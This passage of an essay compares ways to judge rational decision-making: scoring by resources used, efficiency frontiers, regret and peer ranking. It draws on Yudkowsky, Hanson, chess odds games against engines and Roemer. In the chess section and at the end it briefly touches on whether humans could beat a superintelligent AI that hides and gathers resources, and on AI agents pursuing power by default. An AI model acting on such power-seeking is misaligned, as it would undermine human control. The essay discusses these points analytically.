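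Neither the fox nor the contented Ben has steered the world anywhere, so an achievement score that rises when their preferences change does not measure steering. We could prevent this by scoring Ben on the ranking he had before his circumstances affected it. That ranking may still be known for an adult who has recently lost his money, but someone who grew up with little may never have had an earlier one. Elster writes in his preface that constraints can shape the preferences behind a choice. This also complicates the choice reading, in which we judge a poor person's decisions by preferences that poverty may have helped form.

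## Correcting the score for resources used

Hanson objects that measuring optimization power favors wealthy agents. The obvious remedy is to adjust the score for the resources each agent uses, which Yudkowsky had suggested before Hanson objected. Dividing the score by resources ranks Ben above Anna, but this correction fails whenever rich and poor agents face different rates of return.

### Intelligence as efficient optimization

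In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who wanted to measure an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. To Yudkowsky this was like judging programmers by how many lines of code they write, when the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said that lines of code are something programmers spend. Memory and processing power are costs too, so Yudkowsky put them in the denominator:

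intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Because he divides by the resources used, he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. Evolution worked with a whole planet's ecosystem over billions of years, while engineers use far less time and material and are catching up fast. The division also lowers the score of a program that tries every possible solution, because each attempt now counts toward the resources used.

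The post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October 2008) still divides the score by the resources used, but it also requires intelligence to work across many domains, because a program that can only play chess is not intelligent in the way a human is.

Intelligence in this sense is how much steering an agent can do per unit of resource, across many kinds of problem. Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's ends. A brilliant engineer who spends every weekend on a hobby she dislikes is highly intelligent but lacking in instrumental rationality. A slow thinker who knows his limits and pays for advice before signing a mortgage may be more rational than she is, despite being less intelligent. So even a perfect measure of efficient optimization would not necessarily measure rationality.

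### Hanson's production function

Hanson answered that dividing by resources "makes little sense" and that Yudkowsky should think in terms of a production function, which gives the output obtained from each combination of inputs. A farm's inputs might be land, labour and fertiliser, and its output wheat. A mind's inputs would include computing time, memory and features of the mind itself. An economist can then ask how much the output rises when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Doubling the fertiliser rarely doubles the wheat, and dividing wheat by "resources" can't show this. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group so many different tasks and inputs into usable categories, and to decide which inputs count as intelligence.

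Yudkowsky replied a day later in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and conceded that dividing by resources is "a very naive method". He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he thought the second was probably better designed.

The arithmetic supports him. A program that guesses blindly, using one operation per guess, can expect about 40 bits from a trillion guesses, because a trillion is roughly 2 to the power of 40. Two trillion guesses would yield about 41. The first mind therefore does no better than blind guessing, while the second hits a target about half a trillion times smaller than guessing could reach with the same number of operations.

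Yudkowsky doubted that Hanson's method was much less naive than simply dividing output by resources, since a rate of increase does the same division in small amounts. He still wanted to account for resources somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as people. He kept an ordering in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. He argued that human engineers would produce things far superior to biology if they had 3.85 billion years and could run 10⁴⁴ experiments. He accepted that the ordering might be only partial, which would leave some pairs of minds unranked.

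Anna and Ben are one of those pairs. Anna finished with more money but also started with more, so neither did better with the same resources. To rank them, someone would have to give both a million dollars, or both a thousand, and see what they did. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that in the example of the two minds, too, nobody knows what either would achieve with the other's operations. The reader also wondered whether a human with ten times the memory would think better or be overwhelmed. If minds work well only within a certain range of resources, one mind could do better than another when both have little but worse when both have a lot.

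### Inputs without a price

Yudkowsky was also unsure how to count resources that can't be exchanged for one another. Computing cycles are interchangeable, so it makes sense to count them. But if he writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, none of which can replace another, it is unclear to him how much resource he has used. The outputs of thinking are hard to count for the same reason, since a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the value of the first.

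Economists usually put different resources on one scale by using their market prices. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves the valuation to whoever sets the prices, such as hedge funds, so a society with stupid hedge funds will value resources badly. Prices also don't help measure how smart an entire economy is, because the economy itself produces them.

He considered an alternative from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent that allocates its resources well spreads them so that moving a little from one task to another wouldn't help. Expected utility can then serve as the agent's common measure of what its resources are worth. But to use this method, an observer has to assume that the agent allocates well. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may be twice as valuable to it, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

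Even Ben used a resource that hasn't been priced, his time. Suppose he spent 20 hours comparing every product he could buy, and an account like Anna's would have paid him 2 percent without any research. His work raised his gain from $20 to $60, which is $2 an hour. If he could have spent those hours in a job at $15 an hour, he gave up $300 to gain $40. The same research would have been worth $60,000 to Anna. Whether Ben was careful or wasteful depends on the price of his time, which his account balance doesn't show.

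### Gains per dollar

If Ben's research is free, as in the original example, we can use dollars gained as a proxy for output. Anna gained $20,000 on $1,000,000, or $0.02 per dollar, and Ben gained $60 on $1,000, or $0.06 per dollar. Ben scores higher on this ratio, as he does on the choice reading.

If Anna instead chooses the 8 percent fund, she gains 0.08 per dollar and overtakes Ben, although both have taken the best option open to them. Her lead comes entirely from the fund's $100,000 minimum, which Ben can't meet. Dividing her gain by her million dollars corrects for the size of her fortune but not for the better rate it gives her access to.

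The ratio makes the opposite error when returns diminish. Suppose Anna and Ben can each put up to $1,000 in a product that pays 10 percent, and every dollar beyond that earns at most 3 percent. Anna does as well as possible by putting $1,000 in that product and $999,000 in one that pays 3 percent, and earns $30,070. Ben puts his entire $1,000 in the first product and earns $100.

| Case | Anna's gain per dollar | Ben's gain per dollar | Who chose the best option |
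|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.02 | 0.06 | Ben |
| Anna picks the 8% fund | 0.08 | 0.06 | Both |
| 10% on the first $1,000, 3% on the rest | 0.03 | 0.10 | Both |

In the last case, even if Ben overlooked the 10 percent product and settled for 6 percent, he would still gain twice as much per dollar as Anna, who made no mistake.

Hanson's approach handles diminishing returns better. An extra $1,000 would earn $30 for either of them, because they face the same production function and are only at different points on it. But we can't rank decision-makers by rates of increase alone either. If Anna picks the 8 percent fund, an extra $1,000 would earn her $80 and could earn Ben only $60, though again neither made a mistake. These rates help someone decide where to put the next dollar, but judging the two people requires the whole curve, including what each could have earned from the amount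 they had.

Yudkowsky's formula uses bits instead of dollars in the numerator, which puts the rich at a heavy disadvantage. Someone with a thousand times as much money needs a thousand times as many bits to get the same result. Among the 1,024 wealth levels, Anna scored 8 bits and Ben 1, so Anna got 8 bits per million dollars and Ben got 1,000. Anna could not have matched Ben whatever she decided, because even the top level scores only 10 bits.

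### Opportunity cost

Because the formula divides by resources used, not resources owned, Anna can raise her score by investing less. In the case of diminishing returns, she could invest $1,000 at 10 percent, leave the other $999,000 uninvested and match Ben's score of 0.10. Her score would more than triple, but her gain would fall from $30,070 to $100, a terrible decision for someone who wants money.

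A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed a definition of "resource" that explains the mistake. Something is a resource for an agent if it can serve more than one goal and spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another. Spending it then has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best use the agent gives up. Air is not a resource for a hiker, because breathing it takes nothing from her other plans, but it is for a diver with a single tank. Whether something counts as a resource therefore depends on what the agent is ultimately trying to do.

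The commenter concluded that dividing by resources is useful only for intermediate goals. A family has reason to get a new kitchen cheaply because the money it saves can pay for a holiday. Once every goal is counted, though, there is nothing left to save for. The cash in Anna's drawer is part of her final balance, which is all she cares about, so she gets no extra benefit from having left it unused. On this argument, it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent serves its values as a whole.

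The computer scientist Michael Wellman makes a similar point about decisions in *The Economic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Every choice allocates resources, because doing one thing takes attention and effort away from others, and choosing well means weighing the benefits against that opportunity cost. Wellman calls this a tautology, but it matters for scoring. An agent that compares all its options by expected utility has already counted every opportunity cost it cares about, so dividing the result by resources counts those costs twice.

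The argument is convincing as advice to Anna about what to do with her money. But an outsider comparing her with Ben still has to allow for the million she started with. The outsider can do that by looking at what other people achieved with a million, rather than dividing her result by that amount.

### The best result from the same inputs

Economists have measured firms in this way for decades. In *The Measurement of Productive Efficiency* (1957), the economist Michael Farrell proposed judging each producer against the best performance observed among its peers. The best performers form a frontier, which shows the most that anyone in the data got from each combination of inputs. A producer's efficiency is then

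efficiency = own output ÷ best output observed from the same inputs

Suppose other people in Anna's position put a million dollars in the 8 percent fund and earned $80,000. Anna earned $20,000, so she reaches 25 percent of the frontier. If nobody with $1,000 earned more than Ben's $60, he reaches 100 percent. When Anna switches to the fund, she also reaches 100 percent and ties with Ben, as she should. They also tie in the case of diminishing returns.

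Farrell also measured efficiency by how few inputs could have produced the same output. At an 8 percent return, Anna could have earned her $20,000 with $250,000, a quarter of what she used, so she again scores 25 percent. Farrell distinguished this waste of inputs from using them in the wrong proportions for their prices. The waste can be measured without prices, which answers part of Yudkowsky's worry.

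Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes extended the method in *Measuring the Efficiency of Decision Making Units* (1978). They had public programmes such as schools in mind, which use several inputs to produce several results that nobody sells. For each unit they calculated

(*u*₁*y*₁ + *u*₂*y*₂ + …) ÷ (*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂ + …)

where the *y*'s are outputs, the *x*'s are inputs, and the *u*'s and *v*'s are weights that play the part of prices. A computer picks the weights that make the unit look as good as possible, on condition that no unit in the data scores above 1 with the same weights. A school that scores 0.8 therefore falls short of some peer, or some mixture of peers, even on the weights that suit it best.

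Their original version assumes that anyone can scale an operation up or down without changing its rate of return, which would be unfair to Ben. The millionaires in the 8 percent fund would set a standard of 0.08 per dollar for everyone, and Ben would score 75 percent even though the fund won't take his money. Rajiv Banker, Charnes and Cooper dropped this assumption in 1984. In their version, Ben's peers are people with about as much money as he has, or less.

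The method thus depends on having comparable peers. If every millionaire in the data kept their money in a 2 percent account, Anna would score 100 percent, because the frontier is the best result anyone achieved rather than the best possible. If Ben is the only person in the data with as little as $1,000, he scores 100 percent whatever he buys.

The score also needs to account for every input. Suppose somebody else with $1,000 earned 12 percent by investing in an uncle's firm. Ben's score falls to 50 percent because the data record how much money each person had, but not the family connection. Family connections, knowledge and spare time all help people earn more. If the data leave out an advantage like these, people who have it will seem more skilled than they are, and everyone else will seem less skilled.

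Finally, comparing people's scores requires measuring the same output for everyone. The same decision by Anna scores 25 percent if the output is the money she gained, but 94 percent if it is her final balance ($1,020,000 compared with $1,080,000). People who want different things may have no common output.

Luck can distort the frontier too. If one person spends $1,000 on lottery tickets and wins a million, that person becomes the standard for everyone with $1,000, and Ben's $60 scores about 0.006 percent. Stochastic frontier analysis, introduced in 1977, is meant to separate luck from inefficiency by assuming that each follows a particular statistical pattern. It requires many observations, and its results depend partly on the assumed patterns.

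### Chess with missing pieces

Chess comes close to meeting these conditions. Both players want to win, anyone can count the pieces, and many people have played from the same starting position. The rules also forbid players from simply lifting the opponent's queen off the board, which is useful here because it keeps the starting resources fixed. Yudkowsky had rejected chess as a test of intelligence because of this ban, since in real life such a move would be creative rather than illegal.

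Stronger chess players have long given "odds" to weaker ones by starting without some of their pieces. Elo ratings measure strength in games with equal pieces, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. A master is rated roughly 2200, and the world's best player is above 2800. Comparing the results of odds games with the players' Elo ratings shows how much skill a given advantage in pieces can replace.

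In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tried to find out how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat the engine Stockfish 14. Titotal had an estimated rating of about 1100 and Stockfish one of 3549, which implies that titotal would win one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. Stockfish played at the highest level available on the chess site Lichess, but without a rook, two bishops or its queen.

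| Missing from Stockfish's side | Human's advantage in material | Human's win rate | Rating needed for that win rate with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | 30% | about 90% | about 3900 |

The samples are small. The blogger played ten games against Stockfish at queen odds and lost one, describes only four at two-bishop odds, and needed about fifty attempts to win once at rook odds. A few games at knight odds were all hopeless losses. Even so, an extra queen was clearly enough to overcome a gap of more than 2,400 rating points. On the achievement reading, the blogger would rank above Stockfish after those ten games, though nobody who saw the starting position would think the blogger was the better player.

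The results also show that resources are hard to quantify, even in chess. By the usual count, a rook is worth 5 points and a bishop 3, so two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. Yet they raised the win rate from 2 to 50 percent. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. By the time titotal could bring the extra rook into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

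The experiment was a response to the argument that humans could not expect to defeat a far more intelligent AI, however large their advantage in resources. Several readers of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* on LessWrong replied that chess is too confined to settle this, because in the real world a clever agent that starts with little can hide, find allies and gather resources. Others objected that Stockfish looks for the move that works best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, so nothing in its search favors a trap that an amateur would probably fall into.

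Engines built for odds games do look for such traps. The developers of LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero, trained it against a model of strong human players. A participant in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) says it plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest one and avoids piece exchanges. In March 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on these bots, estimated that a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2550 to break even with Leela at queen odds. The amateur who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten was rated 1200 in Lichess blitz. The time limit may explain some of the difference, since Kaufman's estimate is for games of about five minutes a side, but most of it is probably because Leela is the better opponent.

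Progress has been fast. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in November 2025, strong club players and masters in Israel played 31 games against Leela, which started without one of its rooks. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. The humans had an average rating of 2166, and Leela had a performance rating of 2321. No human won with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured with Stockfish.

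Leela faced a harder test in early 2026. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, scoring 20 points to Leela's 14 despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

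Humans still win at smaller odds when they have time to think. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* reports that Grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela by two wins to one in a slow match at knight odds. Thinking time is a resource like the pieces, and the rook-odds results suggest how much it is worth. In blitz, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the slow games in Jerusalem, its performance rating was about 600 points lower.

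Casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which analyses many of these games by the human's rating, suggests that people who keep winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The Jerusalem games avoid most of these problems because the organisers fixed the handicaps and paid for results.

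An extra chess piece has no fixed value in rating points, because stronger players get more out of it. Kaufman, in a passage that titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master. It is worth about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. Dividing a result by the resources behind it therefore can't isolate skill, since the value of the resources depends on who is using them.

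More resources can even make a player worse. The developers of the odds bots limit how many positions Leela examines before each move, to around 800 at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. *Search-contempt* explains that searching past a certain point makes Leela play like the strongest engines in ordinary chess, which are weaker in odds games. Yudkowsky's partial ordering can't rank either kind of engine above the other in general, because which one does better with the same pieces depends on how many pieces they have.

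## Judging a choice by the options the agent had

The choice reading doesn't need a price for resources. It makes no deduction for Anna's million, and instead compares what she did with the money with what else she could have done with it. On this reading, an agent with option set *O* is rational to the extent that the expected utility of its choice comes close to the highest expected utility in *O*, given the evidence it had at the time. The shortfall is its regret:

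regret(*a*) = highest *EU* in *O* − *EU*(*a*)

Regret here is a quantity, not a feeling. Anna could have finished the year with $1,080,000 but finished with $1,020,000, so her regret is $60,000 even if the loss never bothers her. Ben bought the best product available to him, so his regret is zero. Anna's original million is in both of her figures, so it cancels out.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

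Anna and Ben knew exactly what each option would pay. When the results are uncertain, the judgment depends on whether one uses hindsight. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use it. For each way things might turn out, they take the best result any option would have given and subtract the result of the chosen option. They then average these differences, weighted by probability.

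The walker with the umbrella shows how the two versions differ. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 on a dry day. If the walker takes it, the hindsight regret is 5 on a dry day, because leaving it would have been worth 10, and zero in rain. With a 40 percent chance of a dry day, the average hindsight regret is 2 for taking the umbrella and 3 for leaving it. Without hindsight, the regrets are 0 and 1. Taking the umbrella is better by one unit in both versions. The extra 2 units in each hindsight figure come from not knowing the weather, which the walker couldn't avoid. Only the version without hindsight gives a perfect decision-maker a regret of zero, so it suits the choice reading better.

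By that standard, the man who checked three forecasts and got soaked in a freak storm has no regret, because everything he knew favoured leaving the umbrella at home. The man who took an umbrella because his Ouija board told him to stayed dry, but the board gave him no evidence about rain. If most days where he lives are dry and umbrellas are a nuisance, taking one was the worse bet.

The verdict on him depends on whose probabilities count. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes the classical view, on which a rational agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs and needn't know everything. Pacuit considers a similar definition, on which an action is rational if the agent bases it on beliefs that would make it effective if they were true. Someone who sincerely trusts a Ouija board easily meets this definition, so Pacuit's final version requires sound beliefs, and the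 choice reading refers to evidence for the same reason. The drawback is that an observer has to decide what the evidence supported, which people can dispute long after the storm.

Judging a choice by its result can be badly misleading. Suppose a ticket on Lottery Planet costs $1 and has one chance in two million of paying $1,000,000, so that a buyer loses 50 cents on average. If ten million people buy one ticket each, about five of them become millionaires, and nobody else on the planet is rich. People who abstained have no regret, while every buyer made a bad bet with a regret of 50 cents, including the winners, who are now the richest people on the planet.

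The example depends on what the inhabitants want. If a million dollars would lift someone out of misery and a single dollar would make no difference, the prize could be worth more than two million times as much to them as the ticket price, and buying a ticket would be rational. One LessWrong reader ruled out this possibility in a similar example by assuming that everybody is either risk-neutral or risk-averse.

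### Stakes and scales

Regret removes Anna's starting money from the score, but it still depends on how much money she is investing, so a rich person's small mistake can produce more regret than a poor person's large one. Suppose Anna finds a fund that pays 7.99 percent and overlooks the one that pays 8 percent. She has made almost the best choice possible, but her regret is $100. If Ben ignores every product on the market and leaves his $1,000 in a drawer, his regret is only $60.

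Placing each choice on a scale from the agent's worst option to its best repairs this:

score = (*EU* of the choice − *EU* of the worst option) ÷ (*EU* of the best option − *EU* of the worst option)

If the worst thing either can do is leave the money in a drawer, Anna scores 0.999 for choosing the 7.99 percent fund, and Ben scores 0 for choosing the drawer. Anna's original choice, the 2 percent account, scores 0.25, but that score changes when someone adds or removes options.

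| Options on Anna's list | Her worst option | Score of the 2% account |
|---|---|---|
| Account, fund | Account | 0 |
| Account, fund, drawer | Drawer | 0.25 |
| Account, fund, drawer, burning the money | Burning the money | 0.94 |

The best option scores 1 on any list of options, so Ben's perfect choice keeps that score. But the score for Anna's mistake depends on whether burning a million dollars counts as something she could have done. Changing the list can therefore reverse the ranking of two people who both made mistakes.

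Adding bad options never affects Anna's regret in dollars, because the best option stays the same. When regret is measured with hindsight, adding an option can change how the others rank. An earlier paper by Halpern and Leung, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), describes a robot that isn't sure which of several probability estimates to trust. The robot works out each option's expected regret under every estimate, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest. At first this rule favours checking the goods over continuing the delivery. Adding a third option, with twice the gains and losses of continuing, reverses that order, even though the robot doesn't choose the third option. Adding an option never changes how expected utility ranks the others.

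The choice of end points is also open to question. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which looks for common scales for different people's utilities or different moral theories, quotes the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asking why one should fix the best and worst values and not, for instance, the best and the average. Using the average changes the verdict on Anna. Choosing at random among the account, the fund and the drawer would earn her $33,333 on average. If that average is 0 and the fund is 1, the 2 percent account scores −0.29, because it earned her less than the random choice would on average.

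The paper also distinguishes narrow scales, which run from 0 to 1 within each decision, from broad ones, which cover all the decisions an agent might face. On a narrow scale, a choice about lunch counts as much as a choice about a million dollars. If Anna picks the best sandwich on the menu and the 2 percent account, her average is 0.625. She would get the same average with a sandwich that scores 0.25 and the 8 percent fund, and be $60,000 richer. The paper argues for broad scales, partly because combining several theories on narrow scales can lead to ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. On a broad scale, lunch would hardly affect Anna's score, but someone would have to list the decisions she might have faced and decide whether to include those she would have faced without her inheritance.

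### Envying resources and envying choices

Muehlhauser's 2012 post is the fullest defence of the choice reading on LessWrong. He wrote it after a reader of nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences took him to treat success in life as an important measure of rationality. Muehlhauser replies that cognitive scientists usually define rationality by logic, probability theory and decision theory, which are used to test whether a person's beliefs, values and choices fit together. He quotes the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who say that a theory of rational choice can't determine whether it is rational to smoke, but may clarify whether smoking is compatible with a person's other beliefs and choices.

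Someone can therefore believe and choose very rationally and still fail for lack of money, intelligence or willpower. Muehlhauser concludes that rationality, like money and intelligence, predicts success only when other things are equal. He adds that rationality is a weak predictor, at least at the levels people currently know how to teach.

If deciding well only weakly predicts getting rich, then being rich is only weak evidence that someone decides well. Suppose that one person in ten decides well, and that good decision-makers have a 4 percent chance of getting rich while everyone else has a 2 percent chance. Of 1,000 people, 4 good decision-makers and 18 others get rich. Learning that someone is rich raises the chance that they decide well from 10 to about 18 percent, so more than four in five rich people are not good decision-makers.

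Repeated failure may be more informative. In 2023 Yudkowsky restated his slogan about winning more carefully, saying that how much someone is winning is a check on the most rationality they can claim. On this version, a person who keeps losing should doubt their methods, but repeated success proves little. Even repeated losses have to be judged with resources in mind, since Ben has fewer than Anna and will lose to her every year.

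In his discussion of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky had also warned rationalists never to end up envying someone else's mere choices. Muehlhauser notes that they can still envy other people's resources, intelligence and work ethic. This distinction can be used to test whether someone chose well. Ben may wish he had Anna's million, but if he copied her choice and put his $1,000 in a 2 percent account, he would end the year with $1,020, which is $40 less than his own choice gave him. A loser on Lottery Planet made the same choice as the winner, and so can envy only the winner's luck.

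Another LessWrong reader proposed comparing rational and irrational versions of the same agent. The rational Anna has the same million and the same wish for more money, but she picks the fund and ends the year $60,000 ahead of the real Anna, a gap equal to the real Anna's regret. The comparison avoids the problem of units because Anna's preferences rank both results. For the same reason, it can't be used to judge whether Anna or Ben is the better decision-maker.

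Judging a choice by the agent's options also requires deciding what to hold fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whom everyone considers reckless may win because the other driver gives way. If that driver became rational and everyone knew it, the advantage would disappear. A fair comparison between the reckless driver and a rational one must therefore hold other people's beliefs about the driver fixed, which means treating a reputation for recklessness as a resource.

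### Acquiring the missing resources

A trader commenting on *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* makes an objection that also applies to Muehlhauser's list of things to envy. The trader agrees that achieving ambitious goals depends mainly on character, execution and resources, but says that people get these by making rational decisions. The trader also holds that a plan was never the best one if the person lacked the discipline to carry it out. Raemon says that the way to win is sometimes to copy the neighbours and work hard, and the trader answers that in such cases copying them is rational.

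The choice reading is consistent with all of this. Copying, saving and looking for investors are all options, and an agent that overlooks a good way to get money has a large regret. Raemon, by contrast, is writing about the deliberate study of good reasoning, and doubts that it is always worth it, even over a whole lifetime, because the early stages can leave people worse off and the later ones can take too long. Deciding not to study it could therefore be a rational choice.

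The debate resumed in July 2025, when the LessWrong user azergante asked *Why is LW not about winning?* Many of the site's readers want to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Azergante argued that someone who recruits ten researchers achieves more than someone who spends three years on a doctorate, and that Elon Musk is better able to solve alignment than Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, because Musk can hire many researchers. On this view, people who care about a goal should spend much more time gaining money and influence.

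Raemon replied that people had often tried this, with bad results. Musk's involvement from 2014 contributed to the founding of OpenAI, which Raemon considers very bad for the world. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who seemed on track to gain great power, destroyed $8 billion. Raemon thinks groups that focus on winning soon drift into seeking power and reasoning badly. Another participant said that everyone agrees some effort should go into recruiting, and that the hard question is how much.

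So both sides accept that gathering resources can be the best option, but they disagree about its expected utility. Raemon's examples don't settle this by themselves, because a good bet can end in disaster. They count against the strategy only if its risks were foreseeable, though Raemon does call the problems predictable. Similarly, Musk's wealth shows only that he has options Christiano lacks, not that he chooses well.

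### The date from which to count

The trader's objection is stronger against a judgment that covers a single year. Suppose Carla began with $1,000, turned it into a million through twenty years of good decisions, and then put the million in the 2 percent account. Dan inherited a million, lost all but $1,000 in reckless ventures, and then bought Ben's 6 percent product. If we count only this year, Carla has the same regret as Anna and Dan has none, but over their whole histories Carla is an excellent decision-maker with one recent lapse and Dan is a terrible decision-maker.

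Halpern and Leung face the same problem when they ask whether the options an agent compares should include forgone opportunities, meaning plans that its own earlier actions have put out of reach. People do care about these, for instance when they compare a job offer with the career they might have had, though many theorists consider this irrational. In one of Halpern and Leung's examples, a student who tries to minimise the regret she would feel in hindsight plans to play today and study tomorrow. She keeps to this plan if she includes forgone opportunities in the comparison, but if she ignores them, she plays again the next day. Halpern and Leung prove that including forgone opportunities always prevents such reversals as long as the agent learns nothing new along the way.

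An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need this device. The starting date changes how we grade Dan but not what we should advise him. If we include the million he threw away, the regret of every option he has now rises by the same amount, so the 6 percent product remains his best choice.

*Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer, 2024) gives a reasoned starting date for grading people. Roemer, an economist, holds that children aren't responsible for their actions until they reach an age of consent, perhaps 16. Everything that a person did or experienced before that age therefore counts as circumstance. Carla would get credit for the fortune she built as an adult, but Anna would get none for hers at any age, because she didn't obtain it through any choice. Roemer is concerned with responsibility, though, and a twelve-year-old can already choose well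 or badly among her options.

### When more options make choosing harder

Regret measures how far an agent's choice falls short of its best option, so an agent with more options can be more likely to have some regret even if it is just as good at comparing them. Suppose Anna and Ben each pick the better of two products nine times in ten, and each find a favourite by holding a knockout tournament. Ben has four products, so the best one has to survive two comparisons, and he finds it 81 percent of the time. Anna has sixteen, so the best one has to survive four, and she finds it only 66 percent of the time.

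*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) suggests that the comparisons may also become less accurate with more options. Working out an option's utility takes effort, as the economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955, so people with many options may judge each one less carefully. The paper also shows that greater rationality becomes harder to define. With two options, a person who makes smaller errors picks the better one more often. With three or more, smaller errors make the best option more likely to be chosen and the worst less likely, but a middling option can become more or less likely, depending on the kind of error.

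The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard, type II rationality, that takes the effort of deciding into account. An agent meets it by doing as well as it could have done with any combination of thinking and acting. Someone who buys the first decent toaster in the shop can be rational in this sense, because finding the best of forty toasters would take more effort than it is worth. The standard does little to excuse Anna's choice, because she could have spent weeks comparing funds and still come out far ahead. It also makes regret harder to calculate, because an observer has to know what each further hour of thought would have achieved.

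The trader's choice is also hard to judge because nobody can compute the best possible plan for a real life, so in practice people ask whether someone did better than others.

### Comparing people in the same circumstances

Comparing an agent with others who had similar options deals with both difficulties, because they all faced an equally hard choice and nobody has to find the best answer. *Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) traces a method of this kind to works Roemer published in 1993 and 1998. He designed it to measure effort, so that governments could compensate people for their circumstances but not for how hard they had tried.

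Roemer (2002) describes in *Equality of opportunity* a method that sorts people into types with the same circumstances, such as their parents' income, and measures each person's effort by their rank within their type. Suppose effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. If one person from each type has an effort of 1.25, the disadvantaged person is at the top of their type, while the advantaged person outranks only a quarter of theirs. Roemer says that the disadvantaged person tried very hard and the advantaged person did not, because a type's typical level of effort is one of the circumstances its members can't help.

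Effort is hard to observe, so Roemer infers it from results. If everyone in a type has the same circumstances and more effort always leads to a better result, the person at the 60th percentile for income is also at the 60th percentile for effort. In the 2024 paper, Jack's type is white men from advantaged backgrounds, and Jill's is Black women from disadvantaged ones. If both are at the 60th percentile of their types, Roemer says they made equal efforts, even if Jack spent many more hours studying.

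The same procedure could rank decisions by comparing Anna with other people who had a million dollars and access to the fund, and Ben with other people who had $1,000. If 90 of 100 such millionaires earned more than 2 percent, Anna ranks near the bottom of her type, while Ben ranks at the top of his. Ranks are less sensitive to freak results than frontier methods are, because a lottery winner in Ben's type would lower his rank by only one place.

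Roemer acknowledges that his method doesn't separate luck from effort. It also attributes to effort the effects of any circumstance the researcher leaves out. Dividing people into finer types reduces the second problem but requires a great deal of data. Two sexes, two races, an urban or rural upbringing, four levels of IQ and four of parental income make 128 types, which in a population of a million leaves an average of about 8,000 people in each. Roemer says that Swedish records allow more than a thousand types, but that almost no other country has data as good.

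A further problem arises only when the method is used to measure rationality. Ranking people within types gives the median member of every type the same rank. If heirs grow up with financial advisers and choose better as a result, the median heir still ranks the same as the median person with $1,000. Roemer wants this result because nobody deserves credit for having had advisers, but it hides a difference that matters for judging who makes better decisions. Jenkins objects that even for effort, Roemer wrongly treats comparisons between people in radically unequal circumstances as unproblematic. The objection is stronger for decisions, because a percentile measures how well someone chooses relative to their peers, not how well the peers choose.

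### Comparing option sets

Claiming that Anna had better options than Ben requires a way to compare option sets. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops several for agents whose goals we don't know. The simplest is inclusion, under which one position is at least as powerful as another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other offers. Anna's options include Ben's if she can put $1,000 in his product and give away the rest of her money.

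If Anna's options include all of Ben's and they want the same thing, her best option is at least as good as his. So if her choice has a lower expected utility than his, her regret is at least the difference. This means that a rich agent that does worse than a poor one for reasons other than luck must have chosen badly. But Anna finishes ahead of Ben, which doesn't show whether she chose well.

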